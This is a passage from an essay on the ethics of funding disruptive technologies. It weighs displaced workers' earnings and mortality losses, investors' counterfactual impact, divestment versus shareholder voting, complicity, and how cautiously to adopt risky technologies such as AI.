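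Many of the objections to sacrificing people for progress come from the same period, including Kant's puzzle about generations that work only for later ones. But a strong belief in progress can also make people careless about rights. In his lecture, Mokyr mentions the critics Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who feared that a vague commitment to progress would let a dictator decide what it meant. Mokyr's own example is eugenics, the attempt to breed better human beings, which some of the most progressive thinkers of the early twentieth century supported. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. Officials chose these people in advance, unlike the dead of the Vendée.

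Opponents of a disruptive machine can ask investors not to fund it, and investors who agree violate nobody's rights. Stopping a disruptive idea, however, usually takes censorship. The French government tried censoring the *Encyclopédie*, and one result was that Panckoucke had his first edition printed in Geneva.

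## What happens to displaced workers now

In the loom example, each weaver's losses end after ten years. Anyone who funds a technology because its harms are short-term relies on a similar assumption. Critics of the loom also need to know how long the losses last, because each additional year strengthens the weavers' complaint and increases any compensation they are owed. Economists can measure this better for workers today than historians can for nineteenth-century weavers, because governments now record what people earn each quarter and when they die.

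### Pay after a mass layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) uses wage records that Pennsylvania employers filed between 1974 and 1986. It covers people in their twenties to fifties who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their firms between 1980 and 1986, and 14,028 stayed. The records did not show who had quit, so the paper concentrates on people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30%. It estimates what they would have earned if they had kept their jobs, using their own past earnings and the earnings of people who stayed.

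Six years after leaving their jobs, the workers from shrinking firms were earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25% of their old pay. The gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their pay had begun to slip about three years before they left, so a study that used only their last year in the old job as its starting point would have missed nearly half the loss.

Displaced manufacturing workers who found new jobs in the same narrow industry still earned 20% less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Losses were larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was very high, than around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average loss would have been only 30% smaller if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia. They conclude that the workers lost something specific to their jobs with their old employers, but could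 not identify it.

The Pennsylvania study followed long-serving workers who lost their jobs in a severe recession, for many reasons besides new machines. People who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found smaller losses in Connecticut, more than 30% of earnings at first and up to 15% after six years. However, the Pennsylvania study left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in the state, including people who never worked again.

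### Deaths after a layoff

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to federal death records up to 2006. They studied only men, because too few women in the records had served one employer for so long. In the year after a mass layoff, the men who lost their jobs were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who had not. Twenty years later they were still 10% to 15% more likely to die each year. If that extra risk lasted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

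Few people die in middle age, so the absolute numbers are smaller than the percentages suggest. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 others.

The link between job loss and higher death rates held when Sullivan and von Wachter allowed for differences in earlier pay, and when they compared whole firms, including the men who kept their jobs. These checks matter because firms might lay off their least healthy workers first, which would produce the same pattern even if losing a job harmed nobody. The men who lost the most pay also tended to have the largest increases in death rates. Lower average pay could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run effect, which suggests that replacing lost wages might save some lives. Men displaced near retirement age faced little extra risk, perhaps because they could soon draw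 pensions.

The Pennsylvania results may overstate the danger elsewhere because the state's recession was so deep. Studies of layoffs in Europe, where workers usually keep their health insurance and lose less pay, have had mixed findings. One found extra deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after a layoff, and another found none in Finland.

### The telephone operators

Neither Pennsylvania study shows what happens to people who start work after the jobs have gone. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the spread of the dial telephone to study both the workers who were displaced and the generation that came after them. In 1920, connecting calls by hand as a telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, the telephone company AT&T went city by city installing mechanical switches that let callers connect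 themselves.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Women are hard to find in later censuses because they usually changed their names when they married, so the researchers traced them through family trees from a genealogy site. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women who lived nearby.

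Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been 26 or older were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The operators who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. These averages look small partly because many operators would have left work to marry anyway. The women who had hoped to make a career of it lost much more.

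The switch immediately removed 50% to 80% of the operator jobs held by young women. AT&T mostly hired young, white, American-born women, and the lost jobs were nearly 2% of all the jobs that group held. Yet young women who grew up in those cities afterwards were just as likely to be working as those elsewhere. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and others worked in food service. The estimate is not precise enough to rule out a small fall in employment, and the recovery seems to have been weaker in factory towns and during the Great Depression.

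Huemer's argument that displaced workers will find something else to do therefore fits the younger women well, but not a 35-year-old operator who had spent fifteen years at a switchboard.

### When a town recovers

American factory towns recovered in a similar way after competition from Chinese imports. This shock came from trade rather than new technology, so it is useful here only as evidence of how long local losses last. Import growth levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that the most exposed areas still had lower employment rates and income per person in 2019. They also estimate that average real incomes fell in many areas, even with a generous allowance for cheaper goods, though they do not dispute that trade raises national output. Economists had expected people to move to places with more work, but Bertrand (2021)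 points out in a comment on the paper that this largely did not happen.

A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that the exposed areas had by then gained more jobs than they had lost. This finding and the earlier, seemingly opposite one can both be right, because the population of the exposed areas also grew relative to other areas, leaving a smaller share of adults in work.

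The new jobs also went mostly to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, rather than to displaced factory workers, and many were in low-paying industries such as shops, hotels and restaurants. There were roughly ten extra jobs outside manufacturing for each extra factory worker who moved into one. By 2019 the people who had worked in factories in the exposed areas in 2000 were nearly as likely to have a job as factory workers from other areas, but they had not fully made up their lost earnings. Workers who had started on low pay did worst, while the best-paid third had largely caught up.

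An economy can recover from a shock in about ten years by employing new people, so total employment doesn't show whether the people who lost their jobs ever recovered. An official who counted the jobs in one of these towns in 2019 could reasonably have reported a recovery, but a 55-year-old who had moved from a furniture factory to a shop might have disagreed.

### Young workers and AI

So far AI seems to be having the opposite effect to the dial telephone. Most people who already have jobs have kept them, and newcomers have done worse.

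*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to study occupations in which AI could do much of the work, such as software engineering and customer service. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and pay changed little. The decline was concentrated where AI does tasks for people rather than helping people do them. The August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reported that the gap had widened to 19% but still found no widespread displacement.

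*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI are 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earn 13% less. Part of the fall in pay comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries.

Other researchers find little effect on jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped from earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when it included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

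Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, measured exposure by how much people in 321 occupations used the AI model Claude, rather than by estimates of what AI could do. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wages grew more slowly where AI use was high, especially among low earners. Both work for Apollo, an investment firm, but investors would be unlikely to hope for this result. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or similar advancement.

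### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Fairlie and Wu count people who are out of work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count people in particular occupations. A graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop is counted neither as unemployed nor as a software developer. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. A survey that asks workers whether they have lost a job to AI will also miss people who were never hired.

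The 19% is also a relative gap, which can make the loss of jobs look larger than it is. Suppose exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the first group to the second. The exposed group now has 90 and the other has 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work.

The effect on young workers can also be hard to see in figures for all workers. If people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation and their number falls by 19%, total employment in it falls by less than 2%. Edlich and Slok could easily miss a change that small. Household surveys also reach too few recent graduates each month to reliably detect a small rise in their unemployment.

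AI may not be the only cause. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations whose work people can do remotely, which might reflect changes in where firms hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely, so these factors probably don't explain the whole result. Payroll data provide fairly strong evidence that employment has weakened for young people in exposed occupations, but there is only weak evidence that this has made many of them unemployed.

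Neither kind of study has yet followed the people who missed out for long enough to show whether they recover. Businesses have used the current kind of AI widely for only about three years. In Pennsylvania, the worst of the fall in pay had passed after three years, but it was too early to tell whether the rest would last. The studies also cannot show whether new kinds of work will appear, as secretarial jobs did for young women in the 1920s and 1930s, or whether experienced workers will stay safe. Some have already lost out. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study of freelancers whose work and earnings fell after AI programs that write text and make images came out. A strong record did not protect them, perhaps because a client can stop hiring a freelancer without dismissing anyone.

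### If the weavers' losses last longer

Ten years of losses is a fair assumption for a weaver of 55, who will soon retire, but too short for a weaver of 40 whose losses resemble those of the Pennsylvania workers. The table shows what happens if all 1,000 weavers are 40 and retire at 65. The second row roughly follows the Connecticut pattern, with each weaver losing £10,000 a year for six years and £5,000 a year after that. In the third row, the loss stays at £10,000 a year until retirement.

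| | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers' loss over 10 years | £100m | £85m | £70m |
| Weavers' loss over 25 years, halved after six | £155m | £114m | £82m |
| Weavers' loss over 25 years, no recovery | £250m | £174m | £117m |
| Buyers' gain over 50 years | £250m | £129m | £69m |

If the weavers' loss halves after six years, the loom still passes the compensation test at a 3% discount rate, but by £14 million instead of £43 million. If the weavers never recover, their losses equal everything the buyers save in fifty years, and the loom fails the test at any discount rate above zero. In that case, a government that borrowed at 3% to pay the weavers in full could not clear the debt in fifty years, even if it took everything the buyers saved.

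The longer losses also weaken the ex ante defence, which assumes that nobody knows beforehand who will lose. If each loser loses £250,000 instead of £100,000, each person's expected loss rises from about £100 to about £250, which cancels the saving on cloth. These figures leave out deaths. If the weavers' risk of dying rose as much as it did for the Pennsylvania men displaced at 40, the thousand weavers would lose 1,000 to 1,500 years of life in total.

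Graduates who cannot get a first job in an exposed occupation fit the example less well. Wage insurance, which helped older American workers, would pay them nothing because they have no previous wage to measure a loss against. With more than forty years of work ahead of them, they have more time to recover than a weaver of 40, but also more years of lower pay if they don't.

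## How much difference one investor makes

At a 3% discount rate, the loom's net effect on buyers and weavers is a gain of £43 million. An investor who funds the loom causes all of that gain only if nobody else would have funded it. The investor's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happens with their money and what would have happened without it, is often much smaller.

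### If a rival would have paid

Suppose a rival would have funded the same loom two years later. The weavers would still have lost their trade and buyers would still have got cheap cloth, both two years later. A net gain of £43.3 million delayed by two years is worth £43.3 million divided by 1.03², or £40.8 million, so the investor's contribution is about £2.5 million. With no discounting it is zero, because the investment changes only the dates of the gains and losses.

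| When a rival would have funded the loom | Buyers' gain due to the investor | Weavers' loss due to the investor | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years later | £7.4m | £4.9m | £2.5m |
| Ten years later | £32.9m | £21.8m | £11.1m |
| Never | £128.6m | £85.3m | £43.3m |

A rival reduces an investor's credit and blame in the same proportion. An investor who tells a weaver that the machine was coming anyway is using the first row, and can claim only £7.4 million of the buyers' gain. One who takes credit for fifty years of cheap cloth is using the last row, and has to accept £85 million of the weavers' loss. The gain and the loss must come from the same row, although it is tempting to answer critics with the first and admirers with the last. Ord's worry about bringing progress forward starts from the same distinction between causing something and causing it sooner.

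The figures in the table assume that the weavers' loss is the same whenever the loom arrives. But delay shrinks the loss if the weavers will all retire within ten years and nobody replaces them. A two-year delay would then spare them £20 million, so the investor who brings the loom forward makes the total about £12 million worse at 3%, even though the loom still passes the compensation test. "It would have happened anyway" is therefore a weak defence when people could have used the extra time to retire, retrain or move.

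If the first investor pays for the loom, the rival will probably fund something else, perhaps a vaccine or a machine that puts spinners out of work. A full account of the first investor's contribution would include that second project, which nobody can predict.

A more basic difficulty arises when several people are ready to invest. If two investors each want to fund the loom today, either can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. Each investor's counterfactual contribution is therefore zero, yet the weavers still lose £85 million. Counterfactual contribution is a good guide for someone who is deciding what to do and cares only about results, but it is a poor way to assign responsibility afterwards, because it can imply that nobody caused a large loss.

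### Selling shares

When an investor sells shares on an exchange, the shares change owners but the company has the same money as before. Finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen point out that a sale can therefore affect the company in only two ways. It can change who votes, which probably makes things worse if the buyer cares less about the harm. It can also lower the share price, because the seller has to attract a buyer. A lower price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, so fewer of its projects are worth doing.

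*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates the second effect from the share of investors' money that avoids the companies, the companies' share of the market, and how closely their returns follow everyone else's. At the time, about 2% of American stock market wealth was in socially conscious funds. Berk said in an interview, *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* (Gelfand, 2021), that sales by these funds raised the cost of capital by an estimated 0.35 basis points, or 0.0035 of a percentage point. A company that raised £100 million would pay an extra £3,500 a year. A later version of the estimate is 0.44 basis points, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect (2025). With a trade group's much more generous count of ethical investors, the estimate was 8 basis points, or £80,000 a year on the same £100 million, which Berk still thought too little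 to change a company's plans. At least 86% of investors would have to refuse the shares to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

Berk and van Binsbergen also studied how share prices changed when companies gained or lost their ethical status, and could not detect an effect on the cost of capital. That makes the small estimate easier to believe, but it comes from large listed companies and mostly from environmental concerns, so it is weak evidence about young companies that aren't publicly traded.

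The online discussion *Ethical AI investments?* concerns someone who had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview about the danger of human extinction. The seller did not expect to slow AI down but did not want to invest in the end of humanity. One contributor roughly estimated the effect of such a sale by assuming that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares lowers the price by one cent for a month, and that the lower price makes Microsoft's borrowing very slightly more expensive. On about $60 billion of debt, this would cost the company about $5,000. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes on AI, the sale would cut AI spending by about $500.

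Nearly every number in that chain is a guess, as the contributor admitted. The largest technology companies have since begun borrowing much more to build data centres, so borrowing costs now matter more to them. But even ten times the estimate would be $5,000 on a sale of $300,000.

Another contributor objected that a small chance of making a difference is not the same as no difference, and someone else said that treating the two as the same would excuse voting for Hitler, because one vote seldom decides an election. The first objection is correct in principle. A company either builds a factory or does not, so most share sales change nothing, but a rare one might change the decision. The average effect is what counts, and Berk and van Binsbergen's figures suggest that it is tiny for any one seller. The voting comparison works better as a point about taking part in something wrong, where the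 size of the effect may not matter.

### Voting

Berk advises people who dislike what a company does to buy its shares and use the votes. He estimated that about 18% of American stocks had never been held by socially conscious funds, and that it would take far fewer investors to win control of those companies than to deprive them of capital.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model. Each company can pay to prevent some harm to other people, and each investor gives some weight, possibly zero, to what happens to others. Preventing the harm is worthwhile for society if the cost is smaller than the harm.

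The loom example shows why votes do well in this model. Suppose a loom company could spend £1 million helping weavers into other trades and spare them £5 million of losses. A shareholder who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would lose £100 if it did. If they value a stranger's pound at only a thousandth of their own, the £4 million net benefit is still worth £4,000 to them, so they vote yes. Broccardo and colleagues show that if most investors care even slightly about other people, a vote produces the best result for society.

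Selling shares requires people to care much more than voting does. Ethical investors who sell give up a profitable holding, and selfish investors undo some of the effect by buying part of those shares once the price has dropped. Only people who care a great deal will sell, and the result falls short of the best one unless everybody cares that much. Selling can even do harm, by pushing companies to spend more on preventing a problem than the problem costs. But if most shareholders are purely selfish, a vote achieves nothing, and selling works better.

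The model assumes that everybody knows how large the harm is and what preventing it would cost, but investors in a new technology often know neither. Even if shareholders vote for a company to behave well, a selfish buyer can take it over and reverse the decision, though legal changes have made hostile takeovers harder in the United States. Founders can also write rules that prevent shareholders from having control.

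Broccardo and colleagues concede that campaigns to sell shares have one advantage their model leaves out. Newspapers cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, but they can cover a selling campaign every time a famous person or university joins. The publicity might change the opinions of voters and politicians, and so might do more to get weavers compensated than any change in the share price. This seems the best practical argument for selling, but it applies only to people who sell publicly and together, not to someone who quietly sells a few shares.

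### New money

Buying shares from the company itself does give it money. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Those buyers helped fund whatever the company does next. Anyone who bought shares on the Nasdaq exchange the next day paid another shareholder instead.

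Even so, each buyer in the offering probably made very little difference. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, so it would have had little trouble replacing a buyer who stayed away.

Public shareholders also have little voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9%, however many there are. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. A separate trust, whose special share gives its trustees no financial interest, elects most of the board. Public votes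 would matter if the founders could not agree among themselves, because the founders' share would then be voted the way the public had voted.

Broccardo and colleagues expected founders to create this obstacle, and it is common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares. The obstacle also has a benefit, since it stops a selfish buyer from taking over the company and reversing a costly decision to behave well. Whether that protects anyone depends on the founders and the trustees. An investor who buys these shares hoping to change the company by voting is almost certainly wasting the effort.

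An investor makes the most difference when a project has few other possible backers. Johann Fust's loan to Gutenberg was probably hard to replace, because not many people in Mainz in the 1450s had 1,600 guilders to lend on an untried machine. Foundations can be even harder to replace. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for wheat breeding that offered no profit, so no rivals were waiting to fund it two years later if the foundation hadn't. Funders like these are responsible for more of both the good and the harm their projects do.

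A venture capitalist makes more difference when fewer others are willing to invest. The first £200,000 for a strange prototype may decide whether anyone builds it, but when ten firms compete to invest in the same company, the founders can choose one and the other nine invest elsewhere. Venture capitalists who take credit for spotting what everyone else missed are also saying that the result depended on them.

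### Anthropic's early backers

People have argued about whether early money was decisive for Anthropic. Researchers who left OpenAI founded the company in 2021 and said they would put safety first. Its first backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both of whom also give money to reduce the risks of AI. Critics ask why people who think AI might destroy humanity would help start another company that builds it.

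Tallinn argues largely from what would have happened without his investment. He thinks Anthropic's founders would have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, just as other people who left OpenAI did. He spends his profits on AI safety, which those venture capitalists would not have done. His rough policy is to invest in AI and give the proceeds away. He adds that his gifts matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most.

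Tallinn's critics reply that the company needed more than money. They argue that many of its early staff joined because people known for worrying about AI seemed to approve of it, which a venture capitalist's backing could not have shown. Tallinn accepts that pointing to such backers may have helped with recruiting. He is probably right that the money was replaceable, but the approval was harder to replace because few investors had that reputation. It is difficult to say how much difference the approval made.

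Anthropic invited one programmer to invest in an early round, when the company was worth about $1 billion. He refused because he did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or to become biased in Anthropic's favour. He also noticed that he would have had no vote, since he would have invested through a fund whose manager did the voting. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, so he gave up a large profit.

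### Investing and giving the proceeds away

Tallinn's policy can be applied more generally. For example, a charity that helps displaced weavers could buy shares in loom companies as insurance. If the looms spread quickly, the shares will have risen by the time many weavers need help. The charity will lose money if the looms fail, but few weavers will need its help then. Buying the shares on an exchange gives the companies almost no new money.

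The plan works less well for new money. Suppose an investor makes £3 million from the loom and gives all of it to the weavers. If a rival would have funded the loom on the same day and kept the profit, the weavers are £3 million better off. But if the investor's money brought the loom forward by two years and the weavers were about to retire, they lose an extra £20 million and get £3 million back. Whether the plan leaves the weavers better off therefore depends on how replaceable the money was, which the investor has a motive to exaggerate.

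Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so the money may arrive after the people who needed it have lost their homes. Tallinn considers this a serious limit on his own giving, though a stock market listing removes much of the problem. The gift then has to do some good. Some defenders of the plan calculate that a dollar given to an AI safety charity does more than a hundred times as much good as a dollar withheld from an AI company, but they get such figures by multiplying several guesses, including the chance that one small organisation will help to bring about a pause. Companies can also spend part of what they raise on lobbying against the charities.

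### Responsibility that does not depend on impact

Some objections to investing apply even if the investor makes no difference to the outcome. Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs a job, can have one at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought it far from obvious that he should, because George would have to treat his own deepest commitments as just one more item in the calculation.

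Derek Parfit described a different case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony. Almost everyone thinks each torturer acts wrongly, and the most likely reason is that each knowingly joins in something terrible as a whole. Many small shareholders might likewise share responsibility for what their company does with their money.

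The Quakers of Philadelphia acted on this kind of principle in 1758, when their yearly meeting told members to give up slaveholding. Broccardo and colleagues note that the Quakers did not base the instruction on any economic calculation. It therefore did not depend on showing that a member who freed one slave would weaken slavery.

These cases all involve a serious wrong, and complicity requires one. If Mill and Nozick are right that outcompeting people doesn't wrong them, an investor in looms has no wrong to be complicit in. But if introducing the loom is acceptable only when the weavers are compensated, an investor who joined in after Parliament had turned the weavers down took part in a wrong, even if ten others would have done the same. Complicity also comes in degrees. A venture capitalist who sits on the board and chooses the machine that replaces weavers is much more involved than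 a teacher whose pension fund owns a few of the shares.

One contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* saw little consequentialist reason to sell AI shares but thought it wrong to choose to profit from actions that might destroy humanity. They also pointed out that buying a computer helps Nvidia more directly than holding its shares does. Most people would still feel worse about the shares, probably because a shareholder hopes the company will succeed at what causes the harm. In the case of the loom, that feeling is a clearer reason to give some of the profit to the weavers than to refuse to invest. It also applies to buyers of cheap cloth, who gain far more than the investors do.

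Owning shares can also change an investor's judgment, even if it has little effect on the company. Suppose someone holds £1 million of shares in loom companies, and a tax to compensate the weavers would cut their value by 5%, or £50,000. That investor may sincerely come to believe that the tax is badly designed, and nobody, including the investor, can easily tell whether the money influenced that belief. This matters for the conditional position, which asks investors to support compensation that would reduce their returns.

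Giving the profits away does not remove the bias, since a donor with plans for the money still wants more of it. It may also spread the bias to the people who receive the gifts. *the funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), a discussion among people who try to give money where it will do the most good, raises the possibility that grantmakers avoid recommending campaigns to pause AI because some of their donors own AI shares. It also warns that critics could describe charities that take such money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so a great deal of money is involved.

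The discussion contains no proof that any grantmaker has behaved this way, and it would be hard to prove. An investor can reduce the risk by declaring the holding, staying out of decisions about rules for the company, or letting somebody without shares choose where the money goes. Some people suggest investing and then criticising the company in public, but the company may leave early investors who do this out of its next funding round, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

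## How sure an investor must be, and who may decide

Even an investor who owns no shares in loom companies can misjudge the loom, because the weavers' losses are nearly certain but the buyers' gains are only predicted. People who trust such predictions usually point out that disruptive technologies have often hurt people at first and brought benefits later, and they expect the next one to do the same.

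### Examples chosen because they succeeded

This argument would be stronger if people picked their examples at random. Suppose an investor thinks two views are equally likely: an optimistic one, that 95% of great disruptions eventually pay off, and a gloomier one, that only 60% do. If somebody picks three past disruptions at random and all three paid off, the investor should now think the optimistic view about 80% likely, because three successes have an 86% chance on that view and a 22% chance on the other. But someone who searches history for three successes will find them whichever view is true, so the investor learns nothing from them and should stay at 50%.

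The Industrial Revolution and the Green Revolution are famous largely because they made people richer, so they are closer to examples picked for their good outcomes. It also matters who judges the results. Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn’t always good*, thinks the optimists are right about most of the disputes they have in mind, but points out that these come from the past 250 years and from arguments within one society. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the Inca, whose society the Spanish destroyed, so there were no richer Inca descendants to say it had worked out. No historian could write about a technology that ended humanity, so the lack of such a case is weak evidence that it could not happen.

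### Promises that failed

The Great Leap Forward should be considered alongside the successes. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved hundreds of millions of Chinese peasants into communes, set many of them to making steel in small furnaces, and told farmers to plant crops much closer together. In its slogans, it promised a thousand years of happiness in return for three years of hard work. Much of the steel was useless and the harvests fell. Local officials were afraid to admit this, so they reported huge crops, and the state took grain that the villages needed to eat. Most estimates put the famine's death toll between 15 million and 45 million. China became much richer only after later reforms broke up the communes.

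This was mostly a political programme, as a defender of technology might point out, but the planners also believed in its techniques, such as close planting and small furnaces. They could have used the argument from history. Britain and the Soviet Union had industrialised at great human cost, and Mao wanted to overtake British steel production within fifteen years. But that argument leaves out that nobody in China could safely report that the plan was failing, or stop it.

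Some products have also done more harm than good. The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* gives two examples, both from the American engineer Thomas Midgley. He put a lead compound in petrol to stop engines knocking and developed Freon, a gas that made refrigerators practical. The lead poisoned people, Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both.

Investors had much more warning about leaded petrol than about Freon. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and in 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making its lead additive. Researchers already knew that alcohol, like the additive, reduced engine knocking. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. Freon replaced gases that could poison a family if a refrigerator leaked,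 and scientists did not suspect it of harming the ozone layer until 1974. A careful investor could have refused to fund leaded petrol in 1924, but even the most careful would probably have funded Freon in 1930.

### What odds are good enough

Suppose the loom will certainly cost the weavers £85 million, but the buyers may never get their £129 million saving, perhaps because the machines prove unreliable after the weavers have sold their own looms. The expected saving covers the weavers' loss only if the buyers have at least a 66% chance of saving the £129 million. If the weavers' losses last 25 years and halve after six, that chance has to be about 89%.

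Venture capitalists are used to much worse odds, but their backers, unlike the weavers, agreed to the gamble. A success elsewhere in the investors' portfolio doesn't compensate the weavers. If a machine were certain to ruin them and had a 10% chance of bringing the gain, that gain would have to be worth £850 million to break even.

People often escape harm when a technology fails, since a loom that does not work displaces nobody. A technology is more dangerous when it works well enough to spread but not well enough to bring the promised benefit. Leaded petrol was like that, because it sold for decades although there were other ways to prevent engine knock.

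### The pessimists' reading of history

Some people who worry about AI use the same history to reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that farming and industry eventually made life better, but argue that farming first harmed most of the people it affected for about 10,000 years, and industry for about a hundred. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them, and their rulers taxed their surplus and used it to fight wars. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control are exceptions because they helped people almost immediately and kept helping.

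The proposed explanation is that some technologies give people something good directly, such as protection from smallpox or a washing machine, while others change how people produce things or organise themselves, and mostly strengthen people who are already powerful. In Yglesias's similar account, farming fed far more people from the same land, including full-time warriors, who could then drive hunter-gatherers off it.

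The distinction is useful, but the Green Revolution does not fit it. The new seeds changed production, and landlords used them to squeeze tenants, yet many poor families ate better within a few harvests. Freon does not fit well either, because refrigerators helped their owners directly while the gas harmed everyone.

Critics of the pessimists' argument reply that sanitation did harm where it arrived before better farming, because more people survived than the land could feed. That is possible, but it needs evidence, and disease is hardly a kinder limit on population than hunger. Another reply is that farming allowed many more people to exist, most of them with lives worth living. This will persuade someone who adds up well-being across everyone who ever lives, but it offers little to a person whose own life is about to get worse.

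The best reply is that institutions have improved. Norway grew rich from oil without the corruption and conflict that oil has brought to some poorer states, though it already had a varied economy before it found oil. In Britain, factory laws eventually ended the worst abuses of industrialization. But strong institutions can shorten the bad period only if people use them, and Parliament was working well when it turned the weavers down.

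Like the optimists, the pessimists rely on a handful of upheavals that people thought of because they illustrated the point, as some pessimists admit. Two bad periods, one of 10,000 years and one of 100, are also far too few to predict that the next will be shorter still. Even a short one could do lasting damage if it included a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

Both readings assume that the next technology will resemble earlier ones. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this assumption for AI, which they call a "normal" technology, like electricity. If they are wrong, and AI is more like the arrival of a more intelligent species, an investor can learn little from the looms or the vaccines.

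### When waiting is worth it

An investor who can't work out the odds may be able to wait for better information. Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Its example is nuclear weapons, which permanently changed how great powers calculate the risks of war.

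Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast to adopt a technology that might cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, but if a disaster happens, an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

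In their worked example, the new technology starts with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. If none appears, their formula lowers that chance to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. They assume that the damage would be one to five times what the affected industry produces and that half the industries could not return to the old technology. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, industries should switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage and finishing after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, the switch should take almost 60 years.

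In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it can be best to adopt a better technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while most of its benefits lie so far ahead that a few years' delay loses little. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner. Private firms in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, or letting low-risk industries adopt it freely while keeping it out of dangerous ones for some years.

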